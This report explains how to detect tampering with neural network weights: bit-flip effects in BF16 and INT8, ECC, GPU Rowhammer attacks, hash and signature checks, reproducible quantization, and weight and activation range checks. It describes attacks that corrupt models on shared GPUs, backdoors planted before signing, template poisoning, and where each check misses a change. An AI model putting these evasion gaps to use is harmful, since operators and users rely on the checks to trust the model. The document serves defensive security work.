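# Detecting Tampering with Neural Network Weights: Range Checks, Their Limits and the Alternatives

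## How weights are stored and how they come to change

The weights of a neural network, also called its parameters, are the stored numbers that determine what the network computes. The network takes in numbers that represent text or an image, multiplies them by weights, adds the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. During training, a computer runs the network on batches of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The code that runs a language model is short and differs little from one model to another, so almost everything a model can do depends on its weights. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

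A damaged weight rarely stops a model from running. The model's answers may be as good as before, somewhat worse, or gibberish, and a carefully chosen change may cause wrong answers only on certain inputs. Operators therefore need a way to check that a model's weights are still the ones its developer produced. Hardware faults can corrupt a stored number at random. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorized change, and a tamperer can pick one that looks harmless.

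### From the publisher's file to the accelerator

A publisher usually distributes a model as one or more large files that hold the weights layer by layer and describe the shape and number format of each block. A defective chip, or an insider with access to the training computers, could alter the weights before those files exist. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 consecutive weights, out of 2 trillion in the model, jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the hardware produces a wrong value without reporting an error. Meta's staff found the faulty server by checking which machine was responsible for that part of the model. Had nobody caught the jump, a file made from that run could have contained the wrong numbers, and no later comparison with that file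 would have revealed the error.

Users then download the file, generally from an online repository and sometimes from a mirror or a company's internal cache. Anyone who controls the publisher's account or the repository's storage can replace the file, and an interrupted transfer can leave it incomplete. If the publisher signs the file, recipients can detect a replacement, but only if they check the signature.

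The weight file on the user's disk can be changed by any administrator, any program with write permission, or an intruder who has gained that permission. Drives also fail. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta job on about 32,000 graphics processors in which solid-state drives caused 30 of the unexpected interruptions and a firmware bug switched a growing number of drives into read-only mode. A read-only drive stops the work without altering any weights, so these figures are poor evidence of how often a disk returns a wrong number without reporting an error.

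Many operators next convert the weights to a smaller number format, a step called quantization, to save memory and speed up the model. Quantization legitimately changes practically every stored number, so even a correctly converted file does not match the publisher's file byte for byte. The conversion program could also have written anything into the new file. Volunteers often publish converted versions of popular models, and a user who downloads one is trusting the volunteer as well as the original developer.

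Finally, a loading program copies the weights into the memory of an accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). They can stay there for days or weeks while the model answers requests. During that time, the serving software can overwrite them, a hardware fault can corrupt them, and on some machines another user's program can alter them. These changes leave the file on disk intact, and a check made at start-up cannot detect changes that happen later.

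### Two number formats

What a fault or a tamperer can do to a weight depends on how the computer writes the number down. Many current models use BF16 ("bfloat16"), a 16-bit format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e between 0 and 255, and seven fraction bits m. For ordinary values the number is

x = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.m

The last factor is a binary number between 1 and 2. Its leading digit is always 1, so the format doesn't store it. The exponent sets the number's rough size, and the fraction makes it more precise. The computer stores 0.5, which is 2⁻¹ × 1.0, with the exponent 126 (01111110 in binary) and seven zeros for the fraction. The format reserves exponent 0 for zero and extremely small values, and exponent 255 for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result.

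An 8-bit integer, or INT8, can hold only whole numbers from −128 to 127. Each group of weights therefore has a scale factor, and the network multiplies each integer by the scale to get the weight. With a scale of 0.001, the integer 20 stands for 0.020. Some schemes also add an offset. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can represent, and networks generally tolerate this well because the error is a small fraction of most weights.

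### What one flipped bit does

The simplest change is a single bit flipping from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting weights by their approximate size, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) work out how such a flip changes a BF16 value x.

If the sign bit of a weight x flips, x becomes −x. The error is 2|x|, twice the weight's magnitude.

The seven fraction bits stand for 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/128. Flipping one adds its value to the factor 1.m or subtracts it, so the error as a share of |x| is that value divided by 1.m. Since 1.m is never less than 1, the largest error from a single flip is |x|/2, which occurs when the top bit flips and the fraction is zero. Even if all seven bits flip together, the error stays below |x|.

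Exponent bits behave differently. Bit p, counting from 0 at the low end to 7 at the top, contributes 2ᵖ to the stored exponent. Flipping it raises or lowers the exponent by 2ᵖ, which multiplies or divides x by 2 to the power of 2ᵖ. This factor is 2 for bit 0, 256 for bit 3 and 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for bit 7. The value 0.5, for example, has a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the exponent to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN.

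The size of the error also depends on the direction of the flip. Changing a bit from 1 to 0 moves the number toward zero, so the error can never exceed |x|. Each kind of flip affects a weight of 0.0195 (exactly 1.25 × 2⁻⁶, with a stored exponent of 121) as follows.

| Bit that flips | Effect on the weight | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | × −1 | −0.0195 |
| Exponent bit 7 | × 2¹²⁸ | 6.6 × 10³⁶ |
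| Exponent bit 6 | × 2⁻⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit 5 | × 2⁻³² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exponent bit 4 | × 2⁻¹⁶ | 0.0000003 |
| Exponent bit 3 | × 2⁻⁸ | 0.000076 |
| Exponent bit 2 | × 16 | 0.3125 |
| Exponent bit 1 | × 4 | 0.078 |
| Exponent bit 0 | × ½ | 0.0098 |
| Top fraction bit | + 40% | 0.0273 |
| Lowest fraction bit | + 0.6% | 0.0197 |

Only one of these results is obviously absurd, and the pattern is general. Every BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a stored exponent of 127 or less, so its top exponent bit is 0. Flipping any of the other fifteen bits leaves that bit at 0, so the result is still smaller than 2 in magnitude. Only flipping the top exponent bit can produce an enormous value.

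In the usual encoding, an 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127 whichever bits flip. Flipping one bit changes the integer by a power of two, from 1 to 128. With a scale factor of 0.001, flipping the top bit turns 20 into −108 and changes the weight from 0.020 to −0.108. That can be a serious error for the network, but if the operator set the scale so that the largest weight in the layer maps to 127, practically every corrupted integer still represents a value the layer could have contained. The scale factor, often itself a floating-point number, is more vulnerable because changing it rescales every weight in its group.

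Ko and colleagues also measured how random bit flips affect whole models, running 100 trials at each error rate. They restricted the flips to the top exponent bit in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, at a rate that produced about 1.5 flips per trial. In 10 of the 100 trials, the model's score on a multiple-choice test dropped nearly to the level of guessing. At a tenth of that rate, most trials would have contained no flip, but the score still collapsed in one trial. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until the error rate reached about one in 100,000. The flips could hit either weights or activations, which are the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh for each input. The model has about 1 billion weights, and Ko and colleagues counted 156 billion activations, so nearly all the flips must have hit activations. The results show which bits are dangerous,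 but give only a rough idea of how often one flipped weight would ruin a model.

### How often memory fails by accident

Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, and charges leak, wires wear out and circuits have defects. Server makers counter the resulting errors with error-correcting code (ECC) memory. When the hardware writes a block of data, it computes check bits and stores them next to the block. When it reads the block back, it tests whether the data and check bits still agree. The usual scheme can correct any single flipped bit in a block and can detect, but not correct, any two. GPUs set aside 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. Three or more flips in one block exceed the scheme's guarantees. The hardware will usually detect them, but it may mistake the pattern for a single flip, change a correct bit, and return a wrong value without warning.

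The large accelerators in data centers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. According to *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025), today's HBM has two built-in layers of protection, and many accelerators add a third. Ko and colleagues compare two field studies of memory without error correction inside the chip. ByteDance found 0.07 errors per device per month in ordinary DDR4 server memory, and Huawei found 35 in HBM2, about 500 times as many. The machines and workloads differed, so the ratio is rough. The later HBM3 corrects many errors internally, but a single defective driver circuit can spoil 32 bits at once, more than its internal code can repair.

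The best-known figures for the errors that get through come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. HBM3 memory caused 72 of them, about one every 18 hours across the cluster, and silent data corruption caused 6. On the newer job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 155 of 678 interruptions to HBM3, the most frequent cause. They attribute another 37 to silent corruption and related numerical problems, and traced all 37 to seven servers.

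These events are rare on any one device. Meta's 72 interruptions amount to one per 295,000 hours of GPU operation. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher rate for the H100s in Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois, of one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 hours. Delta's older A100s, which have less than half as much memory, had one per 283,271 hours. The H100 figure rests on only 24 errors and includes repeated single-bit errors at one location as well as double flips, so it is not directly comparable with Meta's count of interrupted jobs. At either rate, an operator with one GPU might wait ten years or more for such an error, while an operator with thousands should expect one every few days or more often.

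The hardware caught nearly all of these errors. When a GPU detects an error that it cannot repair, it ends the affected program and later replaces the bad row of memory with a spare. NVIDIA lists both steps, called error containment and row remapping, among the recovery features of its recent designs. On Delta's H100s, recovery or containment worked in 92% of cases. The interruption delays the job but prevents the wrong number from being used to produce answers.

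Silent errors are harder to count. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Many originate in the arithmetic circuits, where memory ECC can't catch them because the check bits are computed from the result after it is already wrong. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-center GPU. Only about 1% of the silently wrong results were infinity or NaN, the two values easiest to spot, and fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events involved a single bit. Calculating the effect of one flipped bit therefore helps show how bad an error can be, but is less useful for predicting what a failing processor will typically write.

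### When another program disturbs the memory

Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program can also deliberately flip bits in GPU memory that it has no permission to write to. The effect, called Rowhammer, had long been known in ordinary computer memory, where intense use of some memory rows can disturb the charge in neighboring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a GPU, using an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and degraded the accuracy of another user's models on the same card. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, then tested 25 cards and found nearly all the A6000s among them vulnerable. They also used flips in GPU memory to gain read and write access to all of the host computer's memory. A further attack, GPUBreach, led to full control of the system, including the AI models on the GPU, according to University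 of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

ECC stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach, because their flips were so sparse that two rarely fell in the same block. Hu and colleagues point out that cards with GDDR6 ship with ECC switched off, so an owner has to turn it on. Even then the protection is incomplete. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) obtained far more flips on four models of workstation card. With ECC off, they found 387 places where two bits flipped within one block of the size they assume ECC protects, and 2 places where three did. With ECC on, their A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset, but they still took control of the host. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, passed NVIDIA's guidance on the attack to its members in August.

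Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested, nor on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The attacker must also already be able to run programs on the GPU. Administrators can watch the card's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, which may reveal an attack, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

More basically, ECC cannot detect a weight replaced through a normal write, however many bits change, because the hardware computes the check bits from whatever it last wrote. If someone swaps the file before loading, or gains control of the machine and overwrites a weight with an ordinary instruction, the memory computes correct check bits for the new number and so reports no error.

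### Two questions a check can answer

A check that covers such cases has to examine the weights themselves or what the model does with them.

Checking whether any weight has changed requires a trusted copy, meaning a version of the weights, or a short code computed from one, that the checker has reason to believe is untouched. Comparing against a full copy detects a change from 0.0195 to 0.0197 as easily as a jump to 6.6 × 10³⁶, because any difference counts. The comparison will find no difference if someone recorded the copy after the damage, or if an intruder rewrote it to match the altered weights. An operator who quantizes a model needs a new copy or code for the converted weights, because they no longer match the publisher's.

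A checker can look for signs of tampering without a trusted copy of the weights. It looks for values or behavior that a sound network would be unlikely to have, such as a NaN, or one enormous number in a layer where all the others are below 1. It would miss a weight that has moved from 0.0195 to 0.0273, because a typical layer holds plenty of weights of both sizes. Range checks, which raise an alarm when a value lies outside recorded bounds, also test only whether values look wrong, even though the bounds come from the untouched model. A layer's smallest and largest weights cannot show whether one of the millions in between has moved.

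## Verifying the model file before loading it

Users who download a model rarely have a second copy to compare it with, so they usually check its cryptographic hash instead. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file in such a way that finding another file with the same hash is infeasible. The publisher computes the hash of the original file, and the user computes the hash of the download. If the two match, the user can treat the files as identical. The publisher's hash must also reach the user unaltered, which the user can check with a digital signature.

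### The procedure

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. The publisher lists the file names and their hashes in a small file called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, using a private key (a secret number) to compute a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.
4. The user downloads the model, the manifest and the signature, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the check fails, the hashes in the manifest are worthless and the user stops.
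5. The user recomputes the hash of every downloaded file and compares it with the one in the manifest.
6. The user loads the model only if every hash matches and no file is missing or left over.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits however large the file is. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system for checking models on graphics processors, explains how such functions work. The program cuts the file into blocks of equal size, which for SHA-256 is 64 bytes. It scrambles the first block together with a fixed starting value, then scrambles each later block with the previous result. Changing one bit therefore alters the result for its own block and for every block after it. On average, half of the 256 final bits change.

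The calculation treats the file as a string of bits, without distinguishing exponent bits from fraction bits, so keeping the change small or the new value plausible does not help a tamperer avoid detection.

Some different files must share a hash, because there are far more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. The chance that a random fault leaves the hash unchanged is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷. A tamperer would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make an altered file match a published hash. Someone who could influence the file before the publisher hashed it could instead prepare two files with the same hash in about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far more than any computer could make. Simple checksums catch most accidental changes but don't protect against tampering, because a tamperer can work out a second change that restores the original checksum.

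### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Besides the weights, a model release contains a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the layers, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the network takes as input. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different releases. Signing a single manifest that covers the whole release prevents this.

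The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned this approach into a common format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the group's signing library on April 4, 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format as a standard that other programs can implement. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work.

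OMS uses a detached signature, which is stored in a separate file beside the model, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the weight files. It works with any model format. The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. An envelope around it adds the signature, and the outer layer contains material for checking the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Red Hat demonstrated verification on a small IBM language model, Granite 3.2 2B. The check succeeded at first but failed after the demonstrator deleted the configuration file, even though the weights hadn't changed.

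The simplest way for a publisher to sign a model is with a bare key pair, but users then have to find out from another source whose key it is. A certificate from a certificate authority ties the key to a name that the authority has checked, whereas a self-signed certificate contains a name that nobody else has confirmed. With all three options, the publisher usually has to guard a long-lived private key, because anyone who steals it can sign altered models.

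The library's developers recommend a different method, keyless signing through the open-source service Sigstore. A developer or an automated training job logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a company can watch this log for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. The log does not block such signatures, so they will go unnoticed unless someone checks it.

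Anyone with a suitable account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the user must also specify whose signature to accept. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that users compare the signer's identity with their own list of trusted publishers before they check any hashes.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA, an early adopter, has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it releases on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Google's repository, Kaggle, has tried a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents this as a blueprint for other repositories. Automatic signing spares publishers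 extra work, but an intruder who took over an account could upload an altered model and receive a valid signature for it.

Fewer systems check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes checking signatures when servers download models as still a manual task. Red Hat does ship a component for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, that verifies a model's signature before the program using the model starts. Administrators have to label the programs they want it to cover.

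The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and government agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, advise organizations to verify models with checksums, hashes or digital signatures. In guidance last updated in March 2026, they also recommend keeping a registry of the model versions that an organization has verified, tested and approved. The guidance groups the three verification methods together, but they differ in strength. A checksum is adequate for detecting a broken download but useless against a competent tamperer.

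An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to safeguard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What it costs for a 16-gigabyte model

A model with 8 billion BF16 weights takes up 16 GB. Suppose its publisher splits the weights into four 4 GB files and adds a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, which formats each user message for the model. The publisher then has seven files to hash, and the four weight files take up nearly all the hashing time.

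Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, the usual format for that model, GPT2-XL is 6.4 GB, so the CPU hashed about 250 MB per second. At that speed, the 16 GB model takes about 65 seconds, or about 16 seconds if the computer hashes the four weight files at the same time and the drive can keep up. Llama 3 405B, at 810 GB, would take almost an hour if the computer hashed its files one after another. Many users will wait less, because the 26 seconds was for the slowest algorithm.

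The signature file is a few kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of the model. Its seven SHA-256 hashes take up 32 bytes each, or 224 bytes in total, and the rest is file names, the signature and the certificate.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it, because an intruder can alter the file on disk in the meantime. A minute of hashing matters little for a server that then runs for weeks, but it is more of a burden for a service that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on the CPU is too slow for production systems that need a check at every stage, now that some models exceed a terabyte.

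Both that paper and *Sentry* move the hashing to the GPU. One method in *Sentry* is a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes each block of the model independently, then hashes the results in pairs until one code remains. Thousands of GPU threads can work on different blocks at once, whereas ordinary SHA-256 has to finish each block before it starts the next. After a small authorized change, the program only has to redo one path through the tree. For a 16 GB model split into 16,000 blocks of 1 MB, changing one weight means rehashing one block and recomputing one hash at each of the 14 levels above it.

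Gan and Ghodsi measured speedups of up to 269 times over their CPU baseline. At their top speed, hashing 16 GB would take well under a second, less time than most drives need to read the file. Their program also hashes the weights after they arrive in GPU memory, so it detects changes made between the disk and the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi assume that no intruder controls the program that performs the check, because such an intruder could make it report success.

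### Where the check can miss a change

Many download pages print a hash beside the link to the file. Users can detect a damaged download by checking the file against this hash, but anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A signature helps only if the user got the public key, or the signer's expected identity, from a separate source. NVIDIA's instructions have users fetch its certificate from the same online service that provides the models. If an intruder takes over that service, users who then download the certificate may receive the intruder's certificate along with the intruder's model. A user who saved the certificate before the takeover can still detect the change. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the verification program before installing it.

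Files outside the manifest are another weakness. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and metadata in releases whose signatures cover only some files, such as the weights. The weights pass verification, but the application behaves differently because it gives the model different text. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs blocks the attack. According to the paper, few open repositories do this because developers treat templates as code they can keep editing.

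The check must also catch added files. A program that hashes only the files named in the manifest will pass a release containing an extra file, even if the loading software then reads that file. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions tell users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified anything. The instructions exclude only two items, both used by the version-control program Git, and a long list of exclusions would be suspicious.

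Even complete verification covers only the file as it was when checked. Detecting later changes to the weights in GPU memory requires further checks while the model runs.

### Models converted after signing

A publisher's signature on the original weights does not match a quantized version of them. CoSAI recommends signing a model again after every step that alters it, including quantization and further training. A signature from whoever converted the model shows who produced the file, but it gives no evidence that the file came from the publisher's weights, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file.

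Anyone who wants that evidence has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. Software developers call this a reproducible build, and over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, have passed such a test. Quantized models are usually published without some of the information needed to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a format widely used to run quantized models on personal computers. Of the 198 that contained a weight file, none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, and only 19 named the version of the conversion program. The original weights and any calibration data were available for at most 148.

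Those settings matter because the conversion program searches for the scale factor that gives each block of weights the smallest rounding error. Some processors compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, this rounding difference can decide which one the program picks, and a different scale changes the integers stored in that block. Two people can therefore convert the same weights without tampering with them and still get files with different hashes.

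Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one. After they worked out the missing arithmetic setting and the number format of each tensor (one of the arrays of weights that make up a model), seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. Their programs for two types of processor also gave identical results once a compiler setting made both round the same way. The setting did not measurably reduce quality. Reproducing the calibration data, which records how strongly each weight affects the model's output, was harder. For one model they recomputed it from the same text, and the small differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted file. A publisher therefore needs to distribute the calibration file and include its hash in the manifest.

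Liu and Tsai require the checker to reproduce the converted file exactly and reject it if a single bit differs. They do so because accepting small differences could let tampering through. In their test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, ordinary variation between computers was large enough to hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or roughly 3 million, when the changes were spread evenly. That share grows as the checker allows for more kinds of computer. Their statistical test also failed to detect an edit aimed at particular weights.

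Until converters publish all their settings, the safest course for operators is to verify the original, convert it on a machine they control, and sign the result with their own key. They can then check the converted file against its new, trusted hash each time they load it.

### Authentic and harmless are different things

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, but the weights may have been corrupted or tampered with before signing. If Meta's staff had missed the 32 corrupted weights in their training run and signed the finished model, every user's check would have succeeded. The check would also succeed if someone had planted a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only on inputs with a particular trigger) before signing. Google says that signing protects users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns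 that hashes and signatures cannot detect changes made before publication.

Publishers can narrow this gap by signing earlier. CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. Comparing the two manifests would reveal such a change. It would not reveal whether an insider had tampered with the training itself, so the Australian guidance calls for both testing and verifying each new version before anyone approves it for use.

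If a signed model turns out to be harmful, investigators can use the signature to determine whether the fault was already in the files when the publisher signed them. Users can also stop accepting that publisher's signatures.

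## Setting range checks and what they catch

If a file matches no published hash, perhaps because a volunteer quantized the model, an operator can still test whether its contents are plausible. The same tests work on weights already in GPU memory. The simplest tests come first because a file that fails them isn't worth testing further.

### Shapes, number formats and invalid values

The first test compares each block of weights with the model's configuration file. The block's shape and number format must match the file, and its length in bytes must agree with that shape and format. A BF16 layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights of two bytes each, so it takes up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. This test catches missing layers, extra layers and incomplete downloads. It cannot catch an altered weight, because changing a weight's value doesn't change its size.

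The program then searches for NaN and infinity. A working model should contain neither, because a NaN weight turns every sum it enters into NaN, and the next layer spreads the NaN further. This search has to come before any comparison with bounds. In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is neither greater nor smaller than any number, so a check that only flags weights above the maximum or below the minimum misses it.

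One flipped bit rarely produces an invalid weight. As Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, weights in image classifiers are usually smaller than 1, so at least two of their eight exponent bits are 0. A NaN ("not a number") value requires all eight to be 1. Invalid values arise more often during calculation, when huge numbers add up to infinity or the network combines several infinities. Jieyang Chen of the University of Oregon and others developed ATTNChecker, a fault detector for language-model training that also targets near-infinite values. Because these are valid numbers, detecting them requires a bound on the size of allowed values.

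### The smallest and largest weight

A program sets a range check on weights by going through the untouched model once and recording the smallest and largest weight. It can record these bounds for the whole model, for each layer, or for each channel (the group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs). Later it compares every weight with the bounds.

*Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024) tested the coarsest range check, one pair of bounds for the whole model, on six networks for tasks such as recognizing images and spoken keywords. The weights were in FP32, a 32-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as BF16 and a longer fraction. Abumandour flipped bits one at a time in up to 100,000 weights per network and looked for harmful flips, defined as those that made the network lose at least 10% of its accuracy.

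| Network | Weights with a harmful flip | Weights with a harmful flip that stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEncoder | 64.99% | 0.59% |
| DS-CNN | 51.95% | 7.94% |
| MobileNetV1 | 9.60% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-8 | 48.74% | 2.81% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.00% | 0.11% |
| DenseNet121 | 32.40% | 0.09% |

The check added an average of 2.46% to the running time, and more on larger networks. It was least effective on DS-CNN, a small keyword-recognition network, where it left 7.94% of the weights exposed. Separate bounds for each tensor lowered that share only to 6.4%, so most of the harmful flips that got past the whole-model bounds also stayed within the range of their own tensor.

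Separate bounds for every channel of the 4,096-by-4,096 layer add only 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the number of weights. They help most where channels differ in scale. A layer-wide range of −0.5 to 0.5 misses a weight that jumps to 0.3, but the channel's own bounds catch it if the channel never exceeds 0.1. Abumandour warns that every extra bound is another number to protect, since an intruder who can widen the bounds can defeat the check. An operator can guard against this by signing the file of bounds together with the model.

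Setting the bounds inside the true range makes less sense for weights. Intact weights keep the same values, so bounds recorded from all of them produce no false alarms. If the operator left out the most extreme 0.1%, the check would flag almost 17,000 intact weights in the 4,096-by-4,096 layer every time it ran.

Even a limit that seems generous can flag untampered weights. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, found only two weights outside the range −2 to 2 in four well-known image classifiers, but a limit of 2 would flag both. They report that forcing the weights of one classifier, AlexNet, into that range lowered its accuracy from 57.55% to 56.50%. Elsewhere they list AlexNet's original accuracy as 56.55%, so the real loss may have been only 0.05 percentage points.

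In a model quantized to 8-bit integers, nearly every corrupted integer still represents a value the layer could contain, so a range check is useful mainly for the scale factors and the few other numbers stored in a larger format.

### Sixteen flips of one weight

Suppose the weights of a BF16 layer range from −0.5 to 0.5, and one of them is 0.02. Its stored exponent is 121, or 01111001 in binary. Any one of the weight's 16 bits might flip.

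| Bit that flips | New value | Size of the change | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | Alarm |
| Exponent bit 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Passes |
| Exponent bit 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Passes |
| Sign | −0.02 | 0.04 | Passes |
| Any of exponent bits 3 to 6 | Between 0 and 0.0001 | 0.02 | Passes |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Passes |
| Any of the seven fraction bits | Between 0.016 and 0.028 | 0.008 or less | Passes |

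Only flipping the top exponent bit takes the weight out of range, so the check misses 15 of the 16 possible flips, or 94%. If the flips are random, most of those misses do little harm. Fourteen of them move the weight by 0.06 or less. The other changes it to 0.32, which is fairly large, but each output of the layer is a sum of many products, and one product of ordinary size seldom determines the result.

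The number of bit flips that raise an alarm depends on the weight's original value. For a weight of 0.04, two of the 16 possible single-bit flips raise an alarm, including the flip of exponent bit 2, which changes the value to 0.64.

Geissler and colleagues found the same pattern in three image classifiers with FP32 weights. They flipped one random bit at a time, in ten rounds of 10,000 flips. Between 1.8% and 2.4% of the flips made a network misclassify an image that it had previously got right, and at least 99.5% of these errors came from the top exponent bit. Since that bit is one of 32, it receives about 3.1% of random flips, so more than half of the flips to it caused an error. Flips to the other bits rarely did. In the undamaged networks, the three exponent bits below the top one were almost always 1, so flipping one of them nearly always shrank the weight.

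Language models also withstand most single flips. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per run in the weights or activations of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. Averaged over the models, accuracy on 13 tasks fell by at most about 5 points. They used FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536 in FP16, compared with 2¹²⁸ in BF16. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,300 in FP16, which is still far outside the layer's range.

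### Bounds on activations

A range check can also cover activations. A weight of 6.8 × 10³⁶ generally produces enormous activations, so the check can detect the change without reading the weights. Checking activations can also detect faults in the arithmetic circuits, which leave the stored weights intact. Because activations depend on the input, a program estimates their range by running a sample of inputs through the untouched model and recording the smallest and largest activation in each layer.

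Chen, Li and Pattabiraman introduced Ranger in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), and later designs built on it. They recorded activation bounds from 20% of the training data, which took about an hour for their largest network. When an activation exceeded its bound, Ranger reduced it to the bound and let the calculation continue.

Ranger's effectiveness also depends on where it applies the bounds. Suppose the activations in one layer never exceed 10 and those in the next never exceed 1,000. Between the two is a pooling step, which passes on the largest of several activations, and a fault in this step turns a 2 into 1,026. If Ranger checked only the two layers, it would reduce the 1,026 only to 1,000, which is 500 times the correct value. Without a fault, pooling never produces a number larger than the ones it receives, so Ranger also applies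 the first layer's bound to the pooling output and cuts the 1,026 to 10 before it reaches the next layer.

In six image classifiers, Ranger lowered the share of random faults that led to silent wrong outputs from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two networks that steer cars, the share fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. One fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. Ranger added 0.53% more arithmetic on average. The networks were small by today's standards, and the faults were in the arithmetic circuits. Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC already protected the stored weights.

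Geissler and colleagues applied the method to altered weights in 2021, using bounds set from 143,000 training images. When a flipped weight led to a wrong answer, at least one activation went out of bounds in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases. Over 99% of the runs that set off an alarm ended in a wrong answer or an invalid value. The miss rate depends on whether one counts all changes or only those that change an answer. A range check on the weight 0.02 misses 15 of 16 random flips, while activation bounds missed about 1% or less of the random flips that changed an answer.

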